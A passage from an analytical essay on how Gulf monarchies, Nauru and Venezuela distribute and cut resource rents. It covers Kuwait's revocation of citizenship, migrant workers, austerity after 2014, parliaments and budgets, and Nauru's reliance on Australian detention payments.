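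### People who were never on the list, or fell off it

Kuwait had a large excluded population long before 2024. The bidun, from the Arabic for "without", are stateless residents, many of them from tribes whose range crossed what became Kuwait's borders. MENA Rights Group's *Joint submission ahead of Kuwait's review by the UN Committee* says most are stateless because Kuwait did not register everyone entitled to citizenship when the state was formed. Their number fell from 220,000 in 1991 to about 85,000 in 2018. The government says some went home or sought asylum elsewhere. It classes those who remain as illegal residents, and says it gives them free health care and that about 35,000 of their children are in education.

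Before Iraq's invasion in 1990, bidun men filled much of the lower ranks of Kuwait's army and police. The state needed soldiers but did not make these men citizens, and it dismissed most of them after the liberation. One bidun man told New Lines that he now felt better off than people newly stripped of their citizenship, because he had a job and "nothing worse can happen to me".

Other rich states have excluded people on a smaller scale:

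- **Qatar** took citizenship from several thousand members of the al-Ghufran clan in 2004 and 2005, saying that they also held Saudi nationality. The state had accused some members of joining a failed coup in 1996. It later restored many of them, but some families were still stateless more than a decade afterwards.
- **Bahrain** took citizenship from nearly 1,000 people between 2012 and 2019, following the uprising of 2011, and the king restored it to 551 of them in 2019. The government resumed the practice in April 2026 with 69 people whom it accused of spying for Iran or sympathising with it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Authorities Strip Citizenship from Dozens of Bahrainis* (2026), all were Shi'a of Iranian heritage, 33 were children and at least 46 became stateless.
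- **Brunei** has about 20,000 stateless permanent residents, mostly ethnic Chinese and many of them born there. They never had citizenship to lose. They cannot own land, and to become citizens they generally have to pass a test of Malay language and culture.

Bahrain saves almost nothing by revoking the citizenship of 69 people, the youngest of whom was 19 days old. The governments of both Bahrain and Qatar treated a whole family or clan as disloyal. Revocation is better suited than prison to punishing a whole group, because it extends to relatives who have done nothing and takes away their livelihood along with their nationality.

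### Foreign workers

Migrants earn wages in Kuwait but are the largest group without a claim on its oil rent. A member of the UN committee put their number at about 3.2 million, some 70 per cent of the population and 85 per cent of the labour force. Most pay a yearly health insurance fee of 100 dinars (about $325), which the government says covers only a fraction of the cost of their care.

These workers are needed, but they have little bargaining power because employers can easily replace any one of them and the law weakens their position further. Since July 2025, migrants in the private sector have needed their employer's permission to leave the country. According to the committee, they cannot change jobs at the outset without the employer's approval, and the interior ministry can expel them in the "public interest" without involving a judge. Committee members cited reports that Kuwait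 deported around 40,000 people in 2025.

Kuwait's delegation denied that the country ties workers to their employers and said that 27,100 workers had used their right to change jobs. That is less than 1 per cent of the migrant population. Workers had also filed about 43,000 complaints about late wages between 2022 and 2025, and the authorities settled most of them out of court. So these workers get some protection, mainly of wages they are already owed.

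Migrants in Kuwait have done better when someone outside the country could bargain for them. In 2018, after the murder of a Filipina maid, the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait. Within months Kuwait signed an agreement that domestic workers could keep their passports and phones. The Philippine government could withhold thousands of workers at once, without risking deportation as the workers themselves would. Even with this leverage, it won them better working conditions but no share of the resource rent.

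### A smaller benefit or a shorter list

A government that wants to spend less on its citizens can cut everyone's benefit or remove some recipients. Suppose, as in the earlier model of revolt, that 1 million citizens receive $20,000 each and the ruler wants to save $1 billion a year.

| | Smaller benefit | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who lose | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Loss for each of them | $1,000 | $20,000 |
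| Citizens who lose nothing | None | 950,000 |
| Saving | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The 50,000 have much more reason to resist than anyone facing a $1,000 cut, but they are far less likely to succeed. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to hesitate before making a general cut because it gives the whole population the same grievance. If rulers instead publish a list of the people affected, most people have reason to check that they are not on it and then keep quiet.

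Those on the list also lose the means to object, because their residence, jobs and chances of reinstatement depend on the ministry that removed them. Most of the women New Lines approached agreed to an interview and then withdrew, or asked the magazine to delete what they had said. The magazine also found little public criticism among other Kuwaitis. A former member of parliament attributed this to fear, while others blamed disappointment with the opposition, so the silence is poor evidence of consent.

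Elections would not necessarily have prevented the campaign. A politician who accused naturalised Kuwaitis of seizing the country's wealth won a seat in 2012. A few years later, when some members proposed giving judges the power to revoke citizenship, a pressure group of citizens by origin helped defeat the proposal. Voters can protect their own benefits by voting to exclude others, and people who have lost citizenship cannot vote against them.

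The wives won more concessions than most. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights reports that after a public backlash, the authorities promised to treat them as Kuwaitis. Unlike the bidun, these women had husbands and children who were still citizens, so taking away a wife's pension would also have hurt citizens in her household.

Revoking some people's citizenship can also frighten those who keep theirs. New Lines asked a young man whose family had broken no rules whether he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti, and he said yes. If the government kept revoking citizenship at the rate of the first two years and chose people at random, each citizen would have about a one in five chance of losing it within a decade. In practice, the risk is much higher for naturalised families and lower for most citizens by origin, which helps keep citizens by origin calm.

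Shortening the list of citizens also saves too little to close a large deficit, so the government has to take something from the citizens it keeps. Kuwait spent about 15,000 dinars per citizen in the year to March 2026. Even if all of that had gone to citizens, spending nothing on the 71,000 people removed would have saved about 1.1 billion dinars, or 15 per cent of that year's deficit. By the same calculation, removing 300,000 people would have covered about two thirds.

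## What Gulf governments cut after oil prices fell in 2014

Between mid-2014 and January 2016 the price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel to below $30. The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council had to cut spending, and they started with contractors and foreign workers. When the cuts reached citizens, several governments soon partly reversed them. Kuwait had the region's strongest parliament when the price fell and has had none since May 2024, so its record comes closest to testing whether citizens' bargaining power protects what the state provides them.

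### The size of the shock

The six Gulf governments lost revenue worth an average of 10 per cent of GDP in a single year, according to *Five Things You Should Know (and Figures You Should See)*, a summary of energy price reforms by the Canadian think tank IISD. All six were soon running deficits. Saudi Arabia's deficit reached $98 billion in 2015, nearly $5,000 per citizen.

A government's fiscal breakeven price is the oil price at which its budget balances. The table gives rounded International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates for 2015, when oil averaged a little over $50 a barrel. The savings figures are Gross and Abdel Ghafar's (2019) calculations of sovereign wealth per citizen in 2017, from *The Shifting Energy Landscape and the Gulf Economies’ Diversification Challenge*.

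| Country | Fiscal breakeven price, 2015 | Savings per citizen, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | $107 | $16,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | $106 | $42,000 |
| Oman | $95 | $10,000 |
| UAE | $73 | $1,085,000 |
| Qatar | $56 | $1,043,000 |
| Kuwait | $49 | $422,000 |

Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Oman needed roughly twice the oil price they were getting to balance their budgets, and they had little saved. Kuwait's budget was close to balance by the IMF's measure, but the government's own accounts, which exclude investment income, showed a $15 billion deficit in the year to March 2016, the first since 1999.

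### Projects and foreigners first

Public wages accounted for up to 45 per cent of Saudi government spending, but Gulf rulers looked for savings almost everywhere else first. Gross and Abdel Ghafar point out that cutting public jobs is much harder than delaying or cancelling construction. Citizens know at once when they lose a job, but few will protest about a planned road that isn't built.

The Saudi government fell behind on its bills. Young's *Economic Reform Barometer*, a survey of Gulf measures from early 2016, recorded complaints from unpaid workers at construction firms with state contracts, and the largest of those firms later dismissed tens of thousands of foreigners. Qatar's state oil company dismissed about 3,000 foreign employees in 2015, and its health service cut about 1,000 people the next year. Kuwait dismissed 3,000 foreign public employees in the first year of a campaign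 to replace them with citizens, which Kuwaitis welcomed. Some employers also dismissed citizens, including Kuwait Airways, which cut 1,350 Kuwaitis.

Oman's accounts suggest that the government favoured cutting projects, but only moderately. Ennis and Al-Saqri (2021) report in *Oil price collapse and the political economy of the post-2014 economic adjustment* that development spending fell by 8 per cent a year from 2015 to 2017, while defence and day-to-day spending each fell by 6 per cent a year. Over three years, that amounts to a cut of about 22 per cent in development spending and 17 per cent in each of the other two.

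Fuel, power and water prices came next.

| Country | Petrol | Electricity and water |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Monthly market-linked price from August 2015 | Abu Dhabi raised water tariffs |
| Saudi Arabia | Up 50% or more, December 2015 | Up for homes and businesses |
| Bahrain | Up about 60%, January 2016 | Up for foreigners and businesses |
| Qatar | Up 30%, January 2016 | Up for homes |
| Oman | Up 23%, January 2016 | Electricity up for large users, January 2017 |
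| Kuwait | Up 40–80%, September 2016 | Up for businesses and apartments, with citizens exempt |

Raising petrol prices was a convenient choice for rulers who wanted to spare citizens. In Qatar and the UAE, foreigners made up nearly nine in ten residents, so they paid much of the increase.

### Saudi Arabia takes and gives back

The Saudi government has taken something from citizens in five main steps since 2015, the last of which takes effect in January 2027.

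| Date | What the government took | What it gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Dearer petrol, power and water | A new water minister |
| September 2016 | Allowances for state employees | The same allowances, in April 2017 |
| January 2018 | 5% value-added tax, dearer petrol and power | Citizen's Account payments, 1,000 riyals a month for state employees |
| June–July 2020 | The 1,000 riyals, and a rise in the tax to 15% | Nothing comparable |
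| January 2027 | Dearer power and water | 500 riyals a month for state employees, pensioners and families on social security |

Complaints about water bills in early 2016 were so loud that King Salman dismissed the minister responsible. That September the Saudi government cut ministers' salaries by a fifth and stopped many bonuses and allowances for ordinary state employees. It restored the allowances less than seven months later.

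Officials said the allowances came back because the budget had improved, and oil had recovered to around $50. But the deficit was still large, and activists had been calling online for protests that week. The king's son Mohammed bin Salman, who ran economic policy, also had a reason to please soldiers and officials. He replaced his cousin as crown prince two months after the allowances came back. All three explanations fit the timing, and the public record doesn't show which is correct.

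The government prepared the next round of cuts more carefully. It set up the Citizen's Account, a monthly cash payment to households with low and middle incomes. It had told outsiders it would not raise prices again until the scheme was working. The first payments arrived in December 2017, days before value-added tax began. Gross and Abdel Ghafar note that Gulf governments struggled to identify poor households because they had never taxed incomes and so did not know what people earned. Within a week of the tax starting, the king also ordered 1,000 riyals ($267) a month for every state employee, regardless of income.

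In 2020 the pandemic brought oil prices down again, and the government ended that allowance and tripled the tax. If shops passed on the whole tax rise, a state employee who earned 10,000 riyals a month plus the allowance and spent 6,000 on taxed goods would have paid 571 riyals more for the same goods. Including the lost allowance of 1,000 riyals, the employee would have been worse off by about 14 per cent of income.

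The king did not reverse these cuts. The pandemic kept people at home and gave the government a good excuse, and by then the crown prince had also jailed many critics and rivals. In the transfer model described earlier, jailing them makes a revolt less likely to succeed, so the ruler has to pay less.

The tax has also lasted longer than the payment that initially softened its effect. If a government replaces a low price with cash payments, citizens may be no worse off that year, but a monthly payment is easy to stop. The monthly 1,000 riyals were paid for two and a half years, and the tax was still at 15 per cent five years after the payments ended.

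### The 2027 budget

The Saudi finance ministry published its 2027 budget in November 2026, after a year in which war had pushed spending 9.4 per cent above plan. The budget lowers subsidies to electricity and water companies, which will charge their customers more. AGSI's *The 2027 Saudi Budget*, by the Gulf economist Tim Callen, gives the deficits:

| Year | Deficit, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.8% |
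| 2026 (estimate) | 4.9% |
| 2027 (plan) | 3.6% |

From January, Saudi homes will pay 21 halalas (0.21 riyals) for each kilowatt-hour up to 6,000 a month, up 16.7 per cent from 18 halalas, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *21 هللة للكهرباء السكنية وريال للمياه في السعودية من أول يناير* (2026). A new fixed charge of 70 to 100 riyals a month will replace the smaller meter fee. Most customers can also expect their water bills to double or triple, according to Stenlund's *Saudiarabien höjer elpriserna rejält* (2026).

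The king ordered the 500 riyals ($133) a month on the crown prince's proposal, and EconoTimes' *Saudi Arabia Sets 500-Riyal Payments Before Utility Tariff Changes* (2026) lists who will get it. A household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours will pay 90 riyals more for electricity and at most 100 in fixed charges, so it will have at least 310 riyals of the payment left for water. Many families on the state payroll may end up better off. Saudis in private firms depend partly on their employers, which will have to pay a Saudi employee at least 5,000 riyals a month, and later 6,000, to count that person in full towards their quota of local staff.

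Some of the budget's larger changes come without compensation. MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports these allocations for 2027:

| Sector | Billion riyals | Change from 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General items, including mega projects | 272 | +6% |
| Military | 263 | +3% |
| Health and social development | 256 | −16% |
| Education | 195 | −5% |
| Municipal services | 93 | +12% |
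| Infrastructure and transport | 38 | −7% |

Planned health and social spending falls by 48 billion riyals, or about $680 per citizen. Part of the fall may reflect the end of emergency spending, and actual spending often exceeds the plan. Still, the government is protecting its army and mega projects better than its clinics and schools, in a year when it expects the economy to grow by 10.9 per cent.

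The pressure on the budget will probably continue. The ministry expects Saudi debt to reach 36 per cent of GDP by the end of 2027, and its ceiling is 40 per cent. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*, thinks debt could pass that ceiling before 2030 if growth does not pick up.

### Kuwait with a parliament

A strike by Kuwaiti oil workers in April 2016 showed that citizens have some bargaining power when the state needs their labour. Thousands stopped work over a plan to put them on a common public pay scale, and crude output fell by more than half on the first day. They went back after three days without a firm concession, but the government did not get the pay scale. In early 2024 it still listed a new public wage scheme among the laws it wanted parliament to pass, according to Kuwait Times.

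Kuwaiti citizens without oil jobs had influence through their members of parliament. When the cabinet proposed higher electricity and water prices in 2016, parliament agreed only after exempting citizens, according to The Energy Year's *Kuwaiti court shoots down petrol price hike* (2016). The increase then applied to businesses and apartment residents, most of whom were foreigners.

Kuwait's cabinet raised petrol prices without asking parliament, the first increase since 1998. Members called an emergency session and demanded compensation for citizens. A lawyer, Nawaf Al Fuzai, sued, arguing that such a decision required a law, and on 28 September a court ordered the government to scrap the increase, The National reported. In October the emir dissolved parliament, whose members had filed three requests to question ministers. The election in November strengthened the opposition. *Opposition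 Gains Shift Kuwait's Balance Of Power* (Weiner, 2016) described this as a threat to the government's plans for its finances.

The government eventually won the petrol case in April 2017, when an appeals court ruled that the cabinet had the power to set prices, according to ConstitutionNet's *Increase of petrol prices was constitutional says Kuwait's Appeals Court* (2017). A citizen could therefore sue the Kuwaiti state over a benefit and win, at least temporarily, which most people in the Gulf could not do.

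Parliament had more influence on later policy. The government became wary of reforms that might anger citizens, postponed value-added tax, and raised fuel and utility subsidies by 12.4 per cent in the 2018–19 budget. The finance ministry said it would not consider changing fuel subsidies again soon without studying the effects.

Kuwait's savings do not easily explain its caution, because Qatar and the UAE had more than twice as much per citizen and raised petrol prices earlier. Qatar is the best comparison, since its breakeven price was also close to Kuwait's. It had no elected parliament and raised petrol prices in January 2016, eight months before Kuwait did. This is some evidence that Kuwait's parliament mattered, though the delay was short and Kuwait's eventual increase was larger. Kuwait's exemption of its citizens from higher electricity prices is weaker evidence than it seems, because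 Bahrain spared its citizens too, and it had neither large savings nor a parliament that could stop its king.

Kuwait's subsidy bill fell by nearly half between 2013 and 2016, to $5.3 billion, but some of that saving cost citizens nothing. A fuel subsidy is the gap between the world price and the price at home, so it shrinks when oil becomes cheaper, even if drivers pay the same as before.

Kuwait's members of parliament could also make provision less secure while defending it. They refused to renew the law that let the state borrow, which expired in 2017. The government had to cover deficits from its General Reserve Fund, the savings it could spend freely, until there were warnings that it might struggle to pay salaries. The members' reasons included a fear that officials would misuse the borrowed money, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Debt, Decree, and Development*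 (2025).

### Kuwait without a parliament

Kuwait's Emir Mishal suspended parliament on 10 May 2024, five weeks after voters gave the opposition 29 of its 50 seats. He blamed political deadlock for blocking economic reform. An IMF staff note that month, quoted by the Middle East Institute, said much the same. If he and the IMF were right, cuts to citizens' benefits should have followed once parliament could no longer stop them.

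| Issue | Before the suspension | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Parliament blocked a new debt law | Decree of March 2025 allows 30bn dinars ($97bn) of debt |
| Value-added tax | Parliament resisted it | A 15% tax on multinational companies from January 2025 instead |
| Public wages | Parliament prevented cuts | No general cut in the first two years |
| Subsidies | Parliament prevented cuts | The 2026–27 budget keeps subsidies on basic goods |
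| Fees | Government planned increases with little effect on citizens | Ministries may set their own charges |
| Future Generations Fund | The treasury could not borrow from it | Decree of September 2026 lets it borrow, within caps |

The emir quickly decreed measures that cost most citizens little. Ten months after he suspended parliament, AGBI (2025), a Gulf business news service, called his economic reforms "half a step forward". The government's programme already included the fees and the corporate tax before the suspension.

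Figures in Zawya imply that Kuwait collected about 22 billion dinars in 2024–25 and spent 23.1 billion. In 2025–26, revenue fell by a quarter, but spending rose by about 2 per cent. Only the last month of that year fell during the war. Al-Jarida's *17 جهة حكومية خفضت مصروفاتها في 2026/2025.. والحصيلة 133 مليون دينار فقط* (2026) reports that 17 public bodies cut their spending by a total of 133 million dinars, less than 2 per cent of the deficit.

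After suspending parliament in May 2024, Kuwait's emir chose to borrow rather than make deep cuts, so parliament was not the main obstacle to such cuts, at least for the first two years. The simplest explanation is that Kuwait's large reserves make lenders willing to lend to it. The emir may also be anticipating parliament's return. He said the suspension would last up to four years, and a parliament elected in 2028 could punish ministers who had cut wages in its absence. Restraints that don't depend on parliament also remained, such as relatives in the ministries and the fear of giving everybody the same grievance.

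Kuwait is a single rich country, and this evidence covers only a short period. Saudi Arabia, which had about a tenth of Kuwait's savings per citizen and no parliament to stop it, cut some employees' income by a seventh in 2020. Nobody knows whether Kuwait's emir would do the same if the treasury were empty.

The absence of a parliament has had earlier effects in other areas. The emir began revoking citizenship on a large scale within months of the suspension, and he let the government use the fund meant for future Kuwaitis for current spending. MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026) describes the caps on this borrowing as strict, but the emir set them by decree and can change them the same way. Neither step reduces the monthly income of the remaining citizens, who are the people best able to cause trouble.

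In July 2026, Kuwait slightly tightened one universal benefit, the ration cards that give access to subsidised food. A ministerial decree limits eligibility for the cards and suspends those of people who resell the food, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait to Suspend Ration Cards of Kuwaitis Caught Reselling Subsidized Goods* (2026). The decree came five months into a war that had stopped most oil exports, so it is weak evidence about the effects of losing parliament.

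### Oman and Bahrain

Citizens of Oman won concessions although they had no real parliament and their government had little money. Petrol prices followed the world market from January 2016, and by February 2017 protesters outside the oil ministry were complaining of a 75 per cent increase. The government capped the price that week. In December it replaced the cap with a card that gave citizens earning less than 600 rials ($1,560) a month 200 litres of cheaper fuel. Six months later it raised the income limit to 950 rials, which made about 69 per cent of the working population eligible.

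After young Omanis protested about unemployment in late 2017, the government promised 25,000 jobs. It could not find them all in the public sector, so it pressed private firms to hire. Ennis and Al-Saqri conclude that even minor austerity tended to be reversed when it caused public anxiety.

Oman borrowed to pay for these retreats. Its debt rose to about 60 per cent of GDP by 2019, which led to the loss of its investment-grade credit rating. Protesters had won temporary relief, but it left the government with less money for the next emergency. After repeated postponements, the government introduced value-added tax in April 2021. Protests over jobs broke out the following month, and the new sultan, Haitham, ordered the creation of tens of thousands of jobs but kept the tax.

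Bahrain ran short of money sooner. By 2018 investors doubted that it could repay its debts, and in October Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE promised it $10 billion. That was about $15,000 per citizen, and almost as much as Bahrain's entire sovereign wealth. In return, they required the government to follow a plan to balance its budget, which included value-added tax and early retirement for civil servants. Bahrainis could not set conditions themselves, and as with the aid of 2011, their benefits depended partly on how much their neighbours feared trouble on the island.

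### Benefits that rulers could not touch

Before the oil price fell, many scholars thought Gulf rulers could not cut energy subsidies without breaking the bargain that kept them in power. Krane's doctoral thesis, *Stability versus Sustainability* (2014), argued instead that cheap energy was a customary privilege, which a ruler could change, rather than an untouchable entitlement. Dubai had already raised its electricity and water prices in 2011.

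Krane and Hung showed in *End of the 'big oil giveaway' is underway in the Persian Gulf* that by 2016 all six Gulf monarchies had raised fuel prices. Three had raised electricity and water prices for citizens' homes, and five had cut power and water subsidies for businesses. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Economic Adjustment and Reform in the Context of a Rentier State* found that governments had made such changes with relative ease and little public opposition.

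The strong form of the old claim is therefore wrong, because rulers raised prices and stayed in power. But Krane and Hung also found that governments had shielded citizens from the worst effects because they were wary of people who could organise on their phones. Almost all of them preserved public jobs, which matter far more to most households than petrol, so the old claim was more accurate about wages than about fuel.

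Higher fuel prices have not always lasted. IISD warned that governments might abandon reforms they had made only because they needed cash. In July 2021, with oil recovering, the Saudi king capped petrol prices and had the state pay the difference.

In a survey of young Arabs that Gross and Abdel Ghafar cite, 90 per cent of respondents in Qatar, Oman and Bahrain and 86 per cent in Saudi Arabia wanted subsidies to continue. This is poor evidence of what they would refuse to accept, since almost anyone would rather keep a benefit than lose it for nothing. Krane surveyed citizens about proposals to raise energy prices and found their views more nuanced than the theory supposed. In 2018, Oman's electricity authorities found that part of the population didn't know the state subsidised its power, and a government can cut a benefit like that fairly quietly until the first bill arrives.

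### New taxes and political voice

In 2015 Mohammed bin Salman said that "the king cannot just wake up and decide to do something", and that changing citizens' allocations required the consent of notable citizens. By 2020 his government had tripled the rate of value-added tax, which no elected body had approved. Four of the six Gulf monarchies now have the tax, and none has given taxpayers new power over how it spends the revenue.

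Elected institutions have, if anything, become weaker. Kuwait introduced its tax on multinationals eight months after its parliament closed. Qatar elected most of its advisory council for the first time in 2021, but voted in 2024 to return to appointing all of it. Bahrain's elected chamber approved value-added tax in 2018, but the authorities had dissolved the main opposition parties and barred their members from standing.

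Oman came closest to consulting people. In 2016 the government invited businesses and civil society to six weeks of workshops on its economic plans, the first time it had involved them in this way. It promised regular progress reports and an independent audit of the results. Ennis and Al-Saqri found that, several years later, neither had appeared.

These taxes were a poor test of the idea that taxation brings representation, because people cannot easily refuse to pay them. Shops collect value-added tax, and customers can avoid it only by buying less. Foreigners also pay it, and they are in no position to demand a vote. Tilly and Levi argue that rulers made concessions because collecting taxes from unwilling people was expensive. Electronic receipts make this much cheaper for a modern tax office.

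An income tax might be different, since people have to declare what they earn. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first in January 2028, at 5 per cent of income above 42,000 rials ($109,000) a year. The government expects only about 1 per cent of the population to pay. If Bates and Lien are right that rulers listen to people who can move their wealth, Oman's may listen to these taxpayers, who could move their money to Dubai.

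## What happened when the revenue collapsed: Nauru and Venezuela

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait could borrow or draw on savings when oil income fell. Nauru (now Naoero), a Pacific island of about 12,000 people, and Venezuela, which had about 30 million, used up both their savings and their credit, then stopped delivering much of what they had promised. Elected governments made many of the decisions that emptied the savings, so the two collapses are also evidence of how far a vote protects people who live on resource rent.

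### Nauru's phosphate

Much of Nauru once consisted of phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Under colonial rule, farmers in Australia, Britain and New Zealand bought it far below the world price. Nauru became independent in 1968 and took over the mine. Hughes, in *From Riches to Rags* (2004), calculated that Nauru exported 43 million tonnes between 1968 and 2001, worth A$3.6 billion in 2000 prices. Prices soared in 1974 and 1975, and those two years brought in almost a fifth of the total. Hughes puts GDP per head in 1975 at $50,000, second only to Saudi Arabia. That figure must be in later prices, because exports that year were about US$104 million for some 7,000 people.

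Nauruans paid no income tax and received free schooling and health care. Immigrants did most of the mining, while the government employed a large share of citizens. The government had so little need of taxes that it did not set up a revenue office until 2011, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Report and Recommendation of the President to the Board of Directors* (2016).

The government knew the phosphate would run out, so it put part of the income into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust. Howes and Surandiran (2021), in *Nauru*, value the trust at A$1.3 billion in 1990, or roughly A$140,000 per resident. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a peak of more than A$1.7 billion. By 2004 only A$0.3 billion remained, and the government was deep in debt.

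Hughes cites estimates that Nauru's national airline lost between $40 million and $80 million a year. Even the lower figure is about a third of average yearly phosphate exports in the 1980s. The most famous loss, a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, cost only about $3 million. The government also overpaid for property in Melbourne and put $60 million into dubious bank instruments, though it recovered some of the money. As phosphate income fell, it borrowed against the trust's assets to keep spending. In May 2004 a lender began seizing mortgaged properties over an unpaid loan of $236 million.

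### Depletion and misuse

Nauru's phosphate exports in the 1990s were worth little more than a fifth of their 1970s level. In Hughes's figures, the tonnage exported fell by two thirds between 1988 and 1991, while the price rose slightly. These figures don't support a report summary in the library of SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment agency, which traces the trouble to a fall in the world price from about 1988.

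Hughes blames the bankruptcy on misuse of the money. She calculates that if Nauru had invested half its export income at 7 per cent a year, it would have had more than $8 billion. This standard is too demanding because it requires a return of 7 per cent after inflation, which few funds earn for three decades, and would have left each resident only about A$2,500 a year to live on. Hughes had also helped with Nauru's early financial planning, so she was not a neutral judge of the people who took over.

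Even under less demanding assumptions, misuse explains why so little replaced Nauru's phosphate income after depletion ended it. Hughes assumes that mining costs took 30 per cent of export income. Nauru could then have saved 25 per cent and spent the other 45 per cent. If the savings had earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, they would have reached about A$1.7 billion by 2001, in 2000 prices. They would have returned about A$52 million a year, slightly more than the A$47 million a year that Nauruans would have been spending on average.

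Nauruans elected the governments that lost the money. Parliament had 18 members, one for about every 320 voters by Hughes's count, so many people must have known their member personally. But the public accounts were years late, and politics was about personalities and access to money rather than policy. Voters also had a stake in the spending, while children, who had the most to gain from saving, could not vote. At the end of the 1990s the government had 1,600 employees, most of them Nauruan, and a candidate who wanted to save the trust would have had to threaten their pay.

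Hughes thinks the money would have been safer if the government had paid it to individuals. She admits that some families would have wasted their share, and her evidence that others would have managed well includes private fortunes that came partly from public funds. But landowners did recover something because they had a personal legal claim as the trust's beneficiaries. From 2013, the government paid them A$90 million as it wound up the trust. Other Nauruans had no such claim, and around that time an estimated 24 per cent of the population lived below the poverty line.

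### When the wages stopped

Nauru's government kept people on the payroll after it could no longer pay them. Gregory reported in the New Zealand Herald that in 2004 public servants had gone more than five months without pay and food was running short. Litwin (2005), in *Technical Assistance to Nauru for the Reform of the Nauru Phosphate Corporation*, found that the corporation's staff had waited more than six months for their pay. The corporation had about 1,500 employees and also supplied the island's power and water, often for only a few hours a day.

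Unpaid wages made Nauru's power cuts worse. The government let employees pay their electricity and water bills with Bank of Nauru cheques, to offset the wages it owed them. The utility company couldn't buy fuel with those cheques because the bank had almost no cash. Most households had few sources of income besides government wages. Asian Development Bank staff estimated that national income per head fell from $2,000 in 2004 to about $500 in 2005.

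Nauru's politicians gave up their own benefits late. Its presidents kept a luxury apartment at the top of Nauru House, the country's office tower in Melbourne, until receivers ordered them out in 2004. By then the building's phones could only receive calls, because Nauru had not paid the bill.

Australia paid for much of the rescue. It covered public servants' wages at Christmas 2003 and ran a larger aid programme from 2005. AusAID's *Annual Program Performance Report for Nauru 2007–08* says many sectors were in crisis when the programme began but had since stabilised. Nauru's government also cut wages and staff, according to the Solomon Times.

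### New rents for old

Nauru recovered mainly by finding other things to sell. In 2001 Australia began paying it to hold asylum seekers who had tried to reach Australia by boat. Australia closed the detention centre in 2008, after a change of government. Nauru's finance minister, Kieren Keke, told The Independent that the centre was worth a fifth of the economy and that losing aid as well would "totally cripple us". Australia reopened it in 2012. Between 2014 and early 2020 the number of asylum seekers on Nauru fell from 1,233 to 211, but Australia kept paying for a largely empty centre. Howes and Surandiran report that the centre directly or indirectly provided 58 per cent of government revenue in 2019–20.

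Nauru got a better price for its fish by bargaining jointly with seven other Pacific countries. The eight countries, whose waters hold about a quarter of the world's tuna, agreed on a common licensing scheme for foreign boats. Nauru's licence income rose from A$25 million in 2013–14 to A$73 million in 2019–20, though high tuna prices also helped.

The table uses figures from the IMF's *Republic of Nauru 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) for the year to June 2025.

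| Source of government income | A$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detention centre | 183 | 51% |
| Foreign grants | 68 | 19% |
| Fishing licences | 52 | 14% |
| Taxes | 44 | 12% |
| Other | 12 | 3% |

Even the taxes depend partly on Australia, since people who work at the centre pay some of them.

In August 2025 Nauru agreed to take up to 354 people whom Australia wanted to deport but could not send home. Many have criminal convictions, and Australia's High Court had ruled that the government could not detain them indefinitely. The Lowy Institute reports that Australia paid A$408 million when the first arrived that October. Of this, A$20 million went to Nauru's government and A$388 million went into a trust fund that the two countries manage together. Australia will also pay up to A$70 million a year, which would bring the total to about A$2.5 billion over 30 years.

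Nauru's renewed sale of citizenship has so far raised very little. The country sold more than 1,000 passports for about $1,500 each between the mid-1990s and 2003, then stopped after the United States objected that criminals and terrorists could use them. In late 2024 it began offering citizenship again, for at least $105,000. The government expected $5.7 million in the first year and hoped eventually to raise $43 million a year. According to the IMF, it took in A$0.24 million in the year to June 2025, about what one or two applicants would pay.

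Nauru is also saving again. It set up a new trust fund in 2015. Australia helps to govern the fund, and borrowing against its assets is banned. The fund held A$412 million in May 2025. If it reaches its target of A$700 million by 2033, the IMF thinks it could pay out A$20–25 million a year without shrinking in real terms. That is only 6 or 7 per cent of current government spending.

### Living on one customer

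Australia is Nauru's only customer for detention, whereas an oil exporter that loses a buyer can usually find another. A change of policy or government in Canberra could end the detention income whatever Nauruans do, and they don't vote in Australian elections. In September 2026, social media posts claimed that a treaty had made Nauruans Australian citizens, but Atkinson showed in *Posts falsely claim treaty grants citizenship rights* that this was untrue.

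That treaty, signed in December 2024, gives Australia a good deal of control. Australia promised A$100 million of budget support over five years and A$40 million for policing and security. In return, Nauru must get Australia's agreement before making any arrangement with another country on security, policing, banking or telecommunications, according to the text in DFAT's *Nauru-Australia treaty between Australia and Nauru*. Either side can end the treaty with 12 months' notice, and neither can take a dispute about it to a court.

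Nauru gave up something valuable by agreeing to that last condition. It once sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over land that mining had ruined before independence, and Australia settled for $57 million plus A$50 million over 20 years. A small state with no army and little money got compensation from a much richer one because a court could hear its case.

Nauru still has some leverage, since Australia has no other country ready to take these people. But under the agreement, Nauru can unilaterally reject a person only if there is a serious and immediate risk to public health or national security, Selby and Blades (2026) report in *'New level of bastardry'*. Australia's government was still withholding the financial terms in September 2026. Australia could stop paying the A$70 million a year, according to Ikonomou and Giannini (2025) in *Australia's deportation deal with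 Nauru to cost $2.5b*.

Little of this gives ordinary Nauruans more power over their own government. Two thirds of Nauruan workers had jobs in either the government or the detention centre in 2019–20, so losing Australia's money would threaten both. *The scandal of Nauru Airlines and Australia's offshore detention regime*, an opinion essay by Feik (2026), argues that the airline, which now has seven Boeing 737s, survives on Australian contracts too. The essay also describes frequent power cuts on the island.

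### Venezuela's missions

Venezuela's oil income was much smaller per person, about $3,000 a year at its peak, but it paid for a large expansion of welfare. Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. After a strike at the state oil company, PDVSA, in 2002–03, he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees. PDVSA then began paying directly for social programmes called missions. One brought Cuban doctors into poor neighbourhoods, another sold cheap food and a third taught adults to read.

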